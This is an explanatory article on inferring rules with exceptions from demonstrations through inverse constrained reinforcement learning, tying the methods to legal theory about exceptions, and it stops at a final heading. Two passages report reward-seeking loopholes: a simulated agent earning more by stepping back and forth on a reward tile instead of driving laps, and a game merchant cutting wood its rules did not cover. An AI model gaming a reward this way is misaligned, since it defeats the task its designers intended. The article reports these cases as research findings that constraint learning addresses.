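# Learning rules with exceptions from behavior: lessons from computational legal reasoning

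## What constraints, norms and exceptions are

In research on artificial agents, a constraint is a limit on how an agent may pursue its goal. For example, a delivery robot should reach the door quickly, but not by driving through the flower bed. Engineers can write such limits by hand or have the agent infer them from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions of someone the engineers assume behaves acceptably. The result is usually one function that marks some situations or actions as forbidden or costly. The rules people live by are more complex, because they have exceptions, and those exceptions have exceptions. Rules also conflict, some take priority over others, and a few apply only to a person who has already broken another rule. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law, the field that builds computer models of legal rules and legal argument, have developed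 ways to represent such rules.

### Decisions under a constraint

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, which for a car might include its position, its speed and the vehicles nearby. The agent picks an action, such as braking or steering left. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the car got there. Each step also yields a reward, a number that is high when, for example, the car makes progress. A policy assigns an action to every state, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search by trial and error for a policy with a high expected total reward.

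Norms concern facts such as "something is blocking the lane" more than raw positions and speeds. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, therefore uses a labelled process, in which each state has a list of the simple facts true in it.

A constrained decision process adds a cost function C and a threshold d. The agent looks for the policy π that does best on reward while keeping expected cost within the threshold:

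maximize over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here R(sₜ, aₜ) and C(sₜ, aₜ) are the reward and the cost of taking action a in state s at time t, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Suppose that crossing the line in the middle of the road costs 1, everything else costs 0, and γ is 1. If d = 0, the car must never cross. If d = 0.1, it may cross once in ten trips on average, whatever the reason. An exception, by contrast, allows crossing only in certain circumstances, whereas the car could use its permitted crossings for impatient overtaking. The formula can represent exceptions only if C varies with the circumstances.

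A constraint function, such as C, gives each state and action a verdict (allowed or forbidden) or a cost. A flat constraint function stores only those verdicts or costs, with no record of separate rules, exceptions or priorities. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning means inferring the constraints from demonstrations when the reward is already known.

### Kinds of norm

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something under stated conditions. In deontic logic, the logic of norms, O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q is true. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so "p is forbidden when q" becomes O(not-p | q). Under the definition Neufeld and colleagues use, a state violates O(p | q) if q is true in that state and p is not.

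A permission can be weak or strong. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. Drivers may hum at the wheel, for example, because nobody has forbidden it. A strong permission explicitly suspends a prohibition, as when a sign lets buses into a street closed to other traffic. Nobody can violate either kind, because a person who doesn't use a permission does nothing wrong. This makes permissions hard to infer from behavior, since a driver who never enters the street may lack permission or may have no reason to go there.

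Obligations, prohibitions and permissions all regulate conduct. A constitutive norm instead defines what something is for the purposes of other rules, in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a van parked in the lane with its engine off might count as an obstacle, while a car waiting at a red light might not. A rule about obstacles is of little use without a norm that settles what counts as one.

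### Four rules about a solid line

Take a two-way road with one lane in each direction, a solid line between them, and these rules:

1. Drivers must not cross the solid line.
2. Drivers may cross it when an obstacle blocks their lane.
3. Even then, drivers must not cross if traffic is oncoming.
4. Whoever has crossed must return at once.

Rule 1 is a defeasible rule, which means its conclusion holds unless a stronger or more specific consideration defeats it. Rule 2 is a strong permission that creates an exception to Rule 1. An exception is a condition under which a rule that would otherwise apply does not settle what to do. Rule 3 is an exception to that exception. If a van blocks the lane while a bus approaches from the other side, Rules 1 and 3 forbid crossing and Rule 2 permits it. The driver therefore needs a priority relation, an ordering that determines which of two conflicting rules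 prevails. Here Rule 3 takes priority over Rule 2, which takes priority over Rule 1.

| Obstacle in the lane? | Traffic oncoming? | Crossing the line | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Forbidden | 1 |
| No | Yes | Forbidden | 1 |
| Yes | No | Permitted | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Forbidden | 3 |

The last row has the same verdict as the top two, but for a different reason, and the difference matters to the driver. It makes sense for a driver behind the van to wait for the bus to pass and then cross, whereas waiting on an empty lane changes nothing.

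Rules can conflict without a set order of priority. Suppose a police officer waves the driver across while the bus is still coming. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of the official British guide for road users, requires drivers to obey police signals. Rule 3 requires this driver to stay put, and none of the four rules ranks one duty above the other. The Hong Kong Transport Department's code lets drivers cross double white lines to follow police directions or to avoid an accident.

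For a driver who broke Rule 1 or Rule 3 by crossing, Rule 4 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force only when someone has violated another obligation. It is most urgent when the driver has broken Rule 3 and a bus is coming. A driver who crossed lawfully to get around the van must also return, but this is an ordinary follow-up duty, and "at once" should then mean "once the van is behind you". Which duty applies depends on the road conditions at the moment of crossing, which the current state may not record.

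Actual road law has the same structure. Under Rule 129 of the Highway Code, drivers must not cross a solid white line on their side, but they may do so to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary, "provided the road is clear". That proviso plays the same role as Rule 3. Rule 165, in the Code's *Using the road*, bans overtaking across such a line and adds "but see Rule 129". *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* has deeper layers of exceptions for very large or slow vehicles at railway crossings. Their drivers must not cross unless they have telephoned and obtained permission. If nobody answers for two minutes, or the telephone is dead, they may cross without permission, but only if they can reasonably expect to get across at a time when trains do not normally run.

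Writing the exceptions into the rule's own condition flattens these layers. Neufeld and colleagues replace a general obligation and a strong permission that applies when q with a single obligation that applies when not-q. Rules 1 to 3 then become the single rule "do not cross unless an obstacle blocks your lane and no traffic is oncoming", which gives the right verdict in every row of the table. Neufeld and colleagues describe the method as possibly tedious but not impossible. However, whoever writes the rule must know all the exceptions, and legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can.

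### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller argued in print over an invented rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is debatable whether roller skates, toy cars and airplanes are, and in those cases a judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

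Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core of a rule depends on its purpose. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park. In his view, people can exclude ordinary cars "without thinking" only because any likely purpose of the rule, quiet or the safety of strollers, would exclude them. Fuller also imagined two men arrested under a statute against sleeping in railway stations. One was a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other had settled in for the night with a blanket and pillow, but police arrested him before he fell asleep. Although only the passenger slept, Fuller clearly thinks a judge could free him and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law.

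Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the station the better example. People can dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger was asleep, so the words are clear and the result is still bad. Schauer distinguishes this problem from vagueness, which people can foresee. Anyone who drafts a rule about headlights after dark knows that it will be unclear how the rule applies at dusk. The problem also differs from what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, the possibility, which even careful definition can't rule out, that a precise term becomes vague when something unforeseen happens. The philosopher J. L. Austin, for example, imagined a bird that meets every criterion for a goldfinch and then explodes.

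Hart later gave a more general reason for doubting that a rule could settle every case beforehand. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he argues that human lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts that will arise, and that their aims are therefore partly unsettled. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in, but not whether it matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car, because that question never came up. If Hart is right, some exceptions are missing from the list because the cases that call for them have not yet come up.

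The same chapter in effect describes learning from demonstrations. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to guess whether it matters that his father used his left hand, did it slowly or put the hat under the seat, with the help of what he knows about churches and what adults care about. A rule in words ("every man must take off his hat") specifies which features count. But Hart thinks this advantage is lost in unforeseen cases, where the reader of a rule has only a plain example to go by and must judge, much as the boy does, whether the new case is similar enough in the respects that matter.

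Schauer rejects Hart's conclusion that legal rules are always open to exceptions nobody can specify in advance. He thinks it reflects a habit of common-law lawyers, who are used to judges routinely adjusting rules as they apply them. A legal system can instead follow the words of its rules and accept some bad results in order to keep judges and police officers from rewriting them. This seems right, but unforeseen cases still arise in such a system, and following the words is a policy for dealing with them. Some rules are also more exposed to unforeseen cases than others. Hart points out that the rule against killing has only a few simple exceptions, such as self-defense, while nobody could list in advance everything that reasonable care requires.

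Ordinary people also don't consistently side with Hart or with Fuller. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that moral purposes affected how people interpreted a rule when conditions favored spontaneous judgment, and that people kept closer to the text when conditions favored analysis. The balance between text and purpose varied from person to person and within the same person. This makes learning from demonstrations harder, because two demonstrators under the same rule may not recognize the same exceptions.

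### A statute as a program

Legal rules appealed to AI researchers partly because they were already written down. Builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, first had to get the knowledge from the specialist. With a statute, they could start from the text. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated about 50 of the 73 pages of a 1981 citizenship law into if-then rules in the programming language Prolog. Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help. A part of about 150 rules ran on a small computer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the team estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules.

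Section 11(1) of the act makes certain people citizens, section 11(2) excludes some of them, and an "unless" in 11(2) restores a few, which is the pattern of Rules 1 to 3. The program's Prolog version of 11(1) adds the condition that 11(2) does not prevent the person from becoming a citizen. Under a method called negation as failure, Prolog treats this condition as met when every attempt to prove the opposite fails. A person therefore counts as an exception only if the program can prove it, and this is safe only if the program has all the relevant rules and facts.

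Another provision treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents turn up later and do not qualify, the conclusion that the child is a citizen must be withdrawn. Sergot and colleagues observe that the drafters do not seem to have considered this case, as the act has no provision for it. For vague terms, the program assumes the favorable answer and attaches it as a condition, concluding for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

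Sergot and colleagues deliberately chose an easy case. The act was fairly self-contained and so new that courts had not yet added precedents to it, and they said explicitly that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, a 2022 assessment by the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, describes the program as a proof of concept. The team also had the text of the statute, which marks exceptions with "subject to" and "unless". An agent that learns from demonstrations sees only that some drivers crossed the line and others waited. What must a learned constraint contain to capture a norm?

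## How constraints are inferred from demonstrations

An agent that sees only what drivers do can still learn from the options they pass up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges that lead to the same goal. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but a lion lives on it, so an expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. An observer who doesn't know about the lion can still conclude that there must be some reason to avoid the lower bridge. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) relies on the same reasoning, that when demonstrators pass up reward, a constraint probably ruled out the higher-reward option.

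Inferring a constraint requires knowing what the demonstrators want. Someone on the upper bridge may be avoiding a lion or enjoying the view. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues point out in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) that it is difficult to say whether behavior reflects a constraint, a reward or both. Most ICRL methods therefore start from a known reward, such as a short travel time.

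### The likelihood of a set of demonstrations

Many of these methods use the maximum-entropy model of behavior, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced to the field in 2008. In this model, demonstrators usually choose trajectories with a high reward but sometimes settle for worse ones. The probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

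The number β describes how consistently demonstrators pursue the task. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows their behavior approaches the optimum. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(β R) over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added hard constraints to the model. A hard constraint makes certain trajectories impossible, so for a set of constraints C the sum runs only over the trajectories that remain. Call this smaller sum Z(C). The likelihood of N demonstrations D is then

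P(D | C) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(β R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

if every demonstration obeys C, and zero otherwise. The rewards of the demonstrations don't depend on C, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by shrinking Z(C). If the trajectories it forbids had a total probability of p, the log-likelihood rises by N ln(1/(1−p)).

In the solid-line example from the previous section, trips that cross the line might have a total probability of 20% when nothing is forbidden. If none of 10 demonstrations crosses the line, a ban on crossing raises the log-likelihood by 10 ln(1.25), or about 2.2, which makes the data about nine times as likely.

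Under this formula, forbidding something that no demonstrator did can never lower the likelihood. Forbidding everything missing from the demonstrations therefore maximizes the likelihood, so every method in this family needs some way to limit what it forbids.

### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry hold back by building up the set of constraints in small steps:

1. Start with no constraints. The candidates are bans on a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as "on the line".
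2. For each candidate, calculate the share of trajectories it would rule out under the current model.
3. Discard any candidate that even one demonstration violates, and add the one that rules out the largest share.
4. Repeat until the best remaining candidate no longer improves the fit by more than a set threshold.

Choosing greedily like this can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on the loss. Two constraints chosen this way rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would, and the guarantee never falls below about 63%, however many are chosen.

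The measure of fit in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how much the model's distribution of trajectories differs from the observed one. A new constraint reduces it by ln(1/(1−p)), the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration. For the ban on crossing, the reduction is 0.22, above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their examples.

Because the gain is measured per demonstration, more data does not help the method infer a ban on something few people would do anyway. At a threshold of 0.1, a constraint has to rule out more than about 9.5% of the probability. Suppose the probability of crossing without a ban is only 5%, and 200 drivers all refrain. The chance of that happening without a ban is less than one in 28,000, but the gain is only 0.05, so the method leaves the ban out. A lower threshold would include the ban but would also let in more false constraints.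 This is a problem for exceptions to exceptions, which often concern rare situations, such as a van in the lane just as a bus approaches.

In Scobee and Sastry's tests, the method both missed a real constraint and inferred false ones. In a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any agent on its way to the bottom-right corner would make that move. In another test, they estimated the reward of 16 volunteers from walks without an obstacle, then recorded them walking around one on the floor. The method found the obstacle but also marked three patches of empty floor as forbidden.

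### Constraints as neural networks

Checking candidate constraints one by one works for a small grid but not for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network ζ(s, a) that gives each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's value ζ(ξ) is the product of the values of its steps, so a single forbidden step brings the product close to zero.

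Training alternates between two tasks. The program first trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. It then compares the policy's trajectories with the demonstrations and adjusts the network in the direction

average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over the policy's trajectories

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This raises ζ where the demonstrators go and lowers it where only the policy goes. In the story of the bridges, the first policy would take the lower bridge, the update would mark that bridge as forbidden, and the next policy would take the upper one. A further term penalizes values below 1, which pushes the network toward the fewest constraints that explain the data.

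In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a simulated agent was supposed to collect rewards by driving laps around a track, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on a single reward tile. With constraints learned from demonstrations, it drove the laps. In other experiments, they forbade two simulated robots to move more than three units backward, and with the learned constraints, both robots performed as well as the demonstrators.

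An imitation-learning method did just as well on those tasks, but the results differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints to new robots, including one with two disabled legs. Only the ICRL constraint let the new robots perform at expert level. The constraints from the imitation method and from a simple classifier produced no violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots with no constraint. Counting violations alone would have missed this problem. It would be just as misleading for a norm with exceptions, since a car that never crosses the line commits no violations but never gets past the van.

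### One driver goes around a van

Suppose one of the ten drivers crosses the line to get around a parked van. A hard ban on crossing gives that trip zero probability, so the likelihood of the whole data set under the ban is also zero. The table compares ways to respond, measured against a model with no constraint, in which each trip has a 20% probability of crossing the line.

| Response | Change in log-likelihood | What the agent may do |
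|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | Minus infinity | Never cross |
| Drop the ban | 0 | Cross whenever it pays |
| Delete the trip as an error | +2.0 on the other nine trips | Never cross |
| Put a penalty on crossing | +0.4 | Cross less often, for any reason |
| Ban crossing only when the lane is clear | +2.0 | Cross only around obstacles |

Scobee and Sastry's method does not learn the ban, because it learns only constraints that every demonstration respects. The remaining evidence for a blanket ban is weak anyway. If drivers were free to cross and did so on 20% of trips, a sample of ten trips would include at most one crossing about 38% of the time.

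Deleting the tenth trip is right if the driver was careless, but not if the driver was following Rule 2, which permits crossing around an obstacle. The other nine trips fit a ban with an exception for vans and a ban without one equally well. The likelihood therefore cannot be used to distinguish an exception from an error until someone decides whether the tenth trip counts as evidence.

A soft cost avoids that decision. In *Making Human-Like Trade-Offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier and colleagues (2021) learn a penalty that is subtracted from the reward, so trajectories with a high penalty become less likely but remain possible. In the example with β = 1, the best-fitting penalty is about 0.8, which reduces the share of crossings from 20% to the observed 10%.

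Gaurav and colleagues instead learn a soft constraint, a cost whose average only has to stay within a limit, like the threshold d in the previous section. Their method repeatedly finds the best policy within the current limit and then raises the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the demonstrators' own average cost within the limit. They prove that the method ends in a policy that behaves like the demonstrators, provided that only one policy earns the demonstrators' reward. Their practical version is easier to compute but loses this guarantee, though it still converged in their experiments.

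Soft costs work well for noisy sensors and occasional mistakes. But the driver behind the van crossed deliberately, and the model records the crossing only as part of a tolerated rate of violations, without linking it to the van.

That leaves the conditional ban, which is correct here and has the highest likelihood of any response that keeps all ten trips. Scobee and Sastry's method combines constraints only by adding one forbidden set to another, so it cannot add an exception to a ban it has already added. To learn the conditional ban, it needs a ready-made feature for "crossing with a clear lane", or it must individually forbid the many states in which the car is on the line and the lane is clear. A neural network can find the combination itself if its input shows the obstacle.

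Even then, a single trip doesn't show which feature matters. If it was raining when the driver passed the van, and dry on the other nine trips, "do not cross unless it is raining" fits the data as well as an exception for the van. Hart's boy in church faced the same problem, but he could draw on what he knew about churches, while the likelihood formula includes no background knowledge that would favor one exception over the other.

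### What behavior leaves undetermined

More demonstrations would settle the question about the rain, but some questions would remain open no matter how many trips the program observed. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Liu, Xu and colleagues give an example in which several different forbidden regions explain the same detour. The demonstrator walks around the middle of a grid, so something in the middle is probably forbidden. The cells along the top and bottom edges might be forbidden too, or the demonstrator might have avoided them only because they lead nowhere useful.

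The methods above resolve such cases by defaulting to the smallest constraint that explains the data, so anything the demonstrators had no reason to do stays allowed. Lindner and colleagues (2024), whose method the survey describes, do the opposite and treat behavior as safe only if it is a weighted average of what demonstrators did. Their method works without knowledge of the demonstrators' reward, but it may perform badly on a new task because it treats all other behavior as forbidden. The choice between these defaults depends on whether it is worse to allow something forbidden or to forbid something allowed, which demonstrations can't determine.

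Demonstrations provide no direct evidence of a permission that nobody uses. One example is the permission for slow vehicles to cross a railway when the telephone at the crossing is dead. If a driver in that position prefers to wait, the data count slightly against the permission, because a ban on crossing would make waiting more likely. If the driver crosses, this shows that crossing was acceptable at that moment, but not whether a strong permission suspended a prohibition or no prohibition existed.

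The same demonstrations may also fit both a ban and a penalty, even though the two lead to different behavior in other environments. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path earns 10 and a detour earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the detour. Either a ban on the shortest path or a penalty of 1.5 for taking it would explain this. If the detour earns only 8 in a new environment, an agent with the ban still takes it, while an agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, because 10 − 1.5 is more than 8. An agent with such a penalty can seem to know an exception to the rule. A car stuck behind a van may cross the line because waiting would now lose it more reward than crossing, but it would do the same behind a slow cyclist with a bus approaching.

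### Failure and the point of no return

Demonstrators avoid both forbidden states and states that would inevitably lead to them. Scobee and Sastry's method therefore also forbids any action that is certain to lead to a state where every action is forbidden, and it repeats this step until it finds no more actions to forbid.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues showed in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), both in theory and in experiments, that constraint learning recovers the states in which failure has become inevitable, not only those in which it has already happened. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube.

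The tube depends on the vehicle. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 8 meters per second squared needs 25 meters to stop. If it is closer than that to a wall and can't steer away, it will crash. A loaded truck that brakes half as hard needs 50 meters at the same speed. A constraint learned from cars would let the truck get too close to the wall, and one learned from trucks would make cars needlessly cautious. The rule "do not hit the wall" is the same for both vehicles, but applying one vehicle's learned constraint to the other does not transfer that rule.

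Rule 3 forbids crossing while traffic is oncoming. Careful drivers also don't pull out when they couldn't get back before a bus arrives, so a program that watches them may learn a single forbidden region that combines the legal prohibition with the limits of their cars. If the law changed, we couldn't tell from the learned function which part to revise.

### Where the field stands in 2026

Research since the survey has made constraint learning safer and more flexible, though mostly still in simulation. Earlier methods let the agent try risky behavior during training or relied on recordings that might contain violations. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs only safe demonstrations. It uses them to learn how the system moves, then runs short simulations with small changes to the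 demonstrators' actions. It trains a neural network to mark the variants that would have earned more reward as forbidden.

The justification is a proof that if a demonstrator's behavior is the best possible within the constraint, any variant that earns more reward must break the constraint somewhere. In five simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those of an earlier method that had access to additional, possibly unsafe recordings. In four mazes, the learned forbidden areas also matched the true ones better, with an average overlap of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the earlier method (1 would be perfect).

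The proof fits physical obstacles better than norms. A driver might give up time out of courtesy to let someone out of a side street, though no rule requires it. The program would wrongly infer that driving on was forbidden. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the proof's assumptions to hold exactly in practice, and they list the need for a known reward among the limitations of their main method.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that all demonstrators have the same preferences. Its program sorts demonstrations into groups with different preferences, estimates each group's reward and searches for constraints that all groups share. In a small grid, one simulated expert liked grass, another liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden,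 but it also marked some ordinary cells that neither expert had happened to visit.

The method handles only hard constraints. On a 5-by-5 grid, its error in recovering them was 0.027, against 0.25 for an earlier likelihood method and 0.36 for a neural one. The separate groups seem to explain little of this gain. Shah and colleagues' own program had an average error of 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs.

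### Context, groups and time

Several variants of constraint inference come closer to norms with exceptions, but the benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' survey don't test for exceptions. The survey opens with drivers merging onto a highway, who can leave smaller gaps in slow, dense traffic and need larger ones in bad weather. But the highway benchmark it describes, which uses recorded German traffic, tests a fixed minimum gap of 20 meters and a fixed speed limit of 40 meters per second. The robot benchmarks likewise test single limits on a position, speed or angle. The survey lists constraints that change with circumstances as an open problem. A network that receives the weather as an input could learn to vary the gap, but it would store only the resulting costs.

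Qiao and colleagues (2023) instead sort demonstrations by the type of agent that probably produced them and infer a separate constraint for each type. If the data included ambulances, such a program might learn one constraint for ambulances and another for everyone else. Both constraints could produce the right behavior, but the program would have no record that ambulances are exempt from a rule that otherwise applies to them, and it would have to learn any change to the general rule twice.

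Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", comes closest to rules that people can read. In *ILCL: Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning from Temporally Constrained Demonstrations*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) search for formulas that explain the demonstrations, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. They alternate this search with training a policy that obeys the current formula. Such formulas can express duties that depend on the order of events, for example "always, if the car has crossed the line, it eventually returns". This captures part of Rule 4, but "eventually" is weaker than "at once", and the formula applies equally to drivers who crossed lawfully and those who did not.

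Such a formula can also state Rules 1 to 3 together, but only in the flattened form that Neufeld and colleagues described, with the exceptions written into the condition. None of these variants represents an exception as a separate rule that defeats another. If the authorities later withdrew the permission to pass obstacles, a program with separate rules could delete Rule 2 and fall back on Rule 1. A program with only the combined formula would need new demonstrations, because the formula does not mark the ban as the general rule.

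## What a single constraint function can and cannot express

A flat constraint function may lack part of the norm behind it even if it is learned without error. It can give the right verdict in every situation, so that a car crosses the solid line when crossing is lawful and otherwise waits. But a car that has already broken a rule also needs a ranking of better and worse violations, which the function can provide only if it stores how serious each violation is instead of a plain yes or no. When lawmakers add or repeal a rule, the car also needs a way to work out the new verdicts, and the function does not contain enough information to do this for every change in the law.

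### Compiling rules into verdicts

Rules 1 to 3 about the solid line can be combined into a single rule: do not cross unless an obstacle blocks your lane and there is no oncoming traffic. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) describes a general procedure for this, which adds the negation of the stronger rule's condition to the weaker rule wherever one rule overrides another.

For larger sets of rules, Neufeld and colleagues automated the work. Their method needs a list of n labels, the simple facts that may be true or false in a state. It also needs a theorem prover for a defeasible deontic logic, a logic of norms in which some rules can override others. The method has four steps:

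1. List all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false labels.
2. For each combination, have the prover derive the obligations that hold there, given all exceptions and priorities.
3. Mark the combination as bad if the prover can derive that p is obligatory but cannot derive p.
4. Forbid every bad combination at all times.

The labels "on the line", "obstacle" and "oncoming" can combine in eight ways. The four combinations in which the car is off the line break no rule. Of the other four, three are bad and one is the lawful crossing around the van.

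Neufeld and colleagues prove that a path, the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, satisfies the resulting formula exactly when it violates no norm. A path that violates a norm does so in some state, and the method has marked that state's combination of labels as bad, so the path breaks the formula. Conversely, a path that breaks the formula passes through a state with a bad combination of labels, where some obligation is unmet. The norms may refer only to the labels or to things that constitutive norms define in terms of them.

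The formula in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) needs one correction to work for norms with exceptions, because it describes each bad combination only by the labels that are true. When a car crosses the line on an empty road, the only true label is "on the line", and banning that label would rule out every crossing, including those the exception allows. Each combination must therefore also list the false labels, which the paper gives to the prover but leaves out of the formula.

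The method also requires a lot of computation. The prover's work on one combination grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, but each extra label doubles the number of combinations. Neufeld and colleagues tested their approach on the Merchant, a small computer game with 29 labels, which make more than 536 million combinations. The program only has to run once, before training, and Neufeld points out that it can skip labels that do not occur in the norms. The game's environmental rules use three labels, which leaves eight combinations.

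The merchant in the game travels through a forest to a market and earns rewards for gathering wood and ore and for delivering them. The environmental rules prohibit deforestation. A constitutive norm makes picking up wood count as deforestation, but a strong permission allows it when the merchant has no wood yet. Under the compiled formula, the merchant's best path was to bring one piece of wood to the market, as intended. However, the merchant still cut wood it was not allowed to pick up, because cutting earned a small reward and the rules covered only picking up. Neufeld and colleagues then added a norm that made cutting count as deforestation too, with a matching permission, and the merchant took wood from one tree and left the others alone.

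Duties to act are harder to handle because the labels describe only states. For the duty to stop at a red light, the prover cannot derive "stop" from any label, so the basic method marks every state at a red light as bad. A second algorithm replaces each action with the conditions before and after it, but this works only if no other event produces the same change. Neufeld gives the example of a duty to sound the horn when an oncoming driver swerves into your lane. If "the other car is swerving and then stops swerving" stands for sounding the horn, the algorithm misses a honk that the other driver ignores and counts a honk when the other driver recovers without one. This difficulty comes from the choice of formalism. Most constraint functions in constraint learning avoid it because they take the action itself as an input.

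### Whether an exception is only a narrower rule

If a program can rewrite a rule's exceptions as conditions without changing any verdict, perhaps the difference between exceptions and conditions is only one of wording. Schauer defended a similar view in *Exceptions* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991), writing that there is "no difference between adding an exception to a rule and simply ...". Finkelstein (2000) quotes this sentence in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception* to dispute it.

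On Schauer's view, whether a rule has an exception often depends on which words a language happens to have. He gives an example in a later book review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. English has the word "fornication", so a lawmaker can ban it. Without that word, the lawmaker would have to ban sex and make an exception for married couples. Likewise, if drivers had a single word for crossing the line on a clear lane, nobody would need Rule 2.

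Finkelstein replies that Schauer conflates two ways a rule can fail. Sometimes applying a rule would defeat its own purpose, and she agrees that such a rule was badly drafted and that repairing it means changing it. But omitting self-defense does not make the law against killing badly drafted, because a separate principle prevails over the law in that case and leaves it unchanged. She does not count the "unless" in "Do not enter unless authorized personnel" as an exception, since it is part of the rule, but she does count a doctor who runs through the door to treat a heart attack. Her account requires a legal system with more than one value, at least for practical purposes, because rules that all serve a single purpose cannot conflict in this way.

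This explains why lawyers keep the law against killing separate from the law of self-defense, but Schauer could answer that both ways of writing the law acquit the same people. Finkelstein's stronger point is about cases where the facts are unclear. In American criminal law, the prosecution must prove every element of an offense beyond a reasonable doubt, but a state may require the defendant to prove a separate defense.

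Suppose a camera photographs a car on the wrong side of the solid line, but the picture doesn't show whether a van was blocking the lane. If the law forbids crossing and treats obstacles as a defense, the driver may have to prove the van was there. If the law forbids "crossing on a clear lane", the police have to prove the lane was clear. Without more evidence, the driver loses under the first law and wins under the second, though both laws give the same result when the facts are known.

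The legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida builds a general theory of exceptions on this point in his book *Allowing for Exceptions*. According to a review in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books, his theory requires that nobody has proved the exception to a given standard, which is different from the exception being absent. In his own review, Schauer calls the burden-of-proof solution "more than plausible". A constraint function could reproduce this solution, but only if its inputs distinguished "no obstacle" from "unknown whether there is an obstacle", as when a car's camera is dirty.

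Holton (2010) raises a different objection in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. Schauer's rewriting requires a list of the exceptions, but Hart thought that some rules have exceptions nobody could list in full. His example was a promise to visit a friend, which you may break if keeping it would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill. Holton shows how such a rule could still bind by adding a condition he calls "That's it", meaning that no other true rule and set of facts supersedes the ones in the argument. "You may not kill, and that's it" holds unless some further rule, such as one about self-defense, applies and reverses the result. The condition refers to all other rules without naming them, so a rule can be definite before anyone has listed all its exceptions. Hard cases are still just as hard, because somebody has to judge whether a further rule applies.

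Verdicts also leave out why something is allowed. In his review, Schauer contrasts a person running faster than a 20 mph speed limit with a driver who exceeds it to get a gravely wounded passenger to the hospital. The limit applies only to the driver, but something more important overrides it. A flat function marks both as allowed. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses two signals for each norm, one for whether the agent complies and one for whether something has defeated the norm. It also aims to record whether the agent itself brought about the defeat. Without that record, a car that pushed a trash can into its own lane could then lawfully drive around it.

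### Why "always" cannot mean "obligatory"

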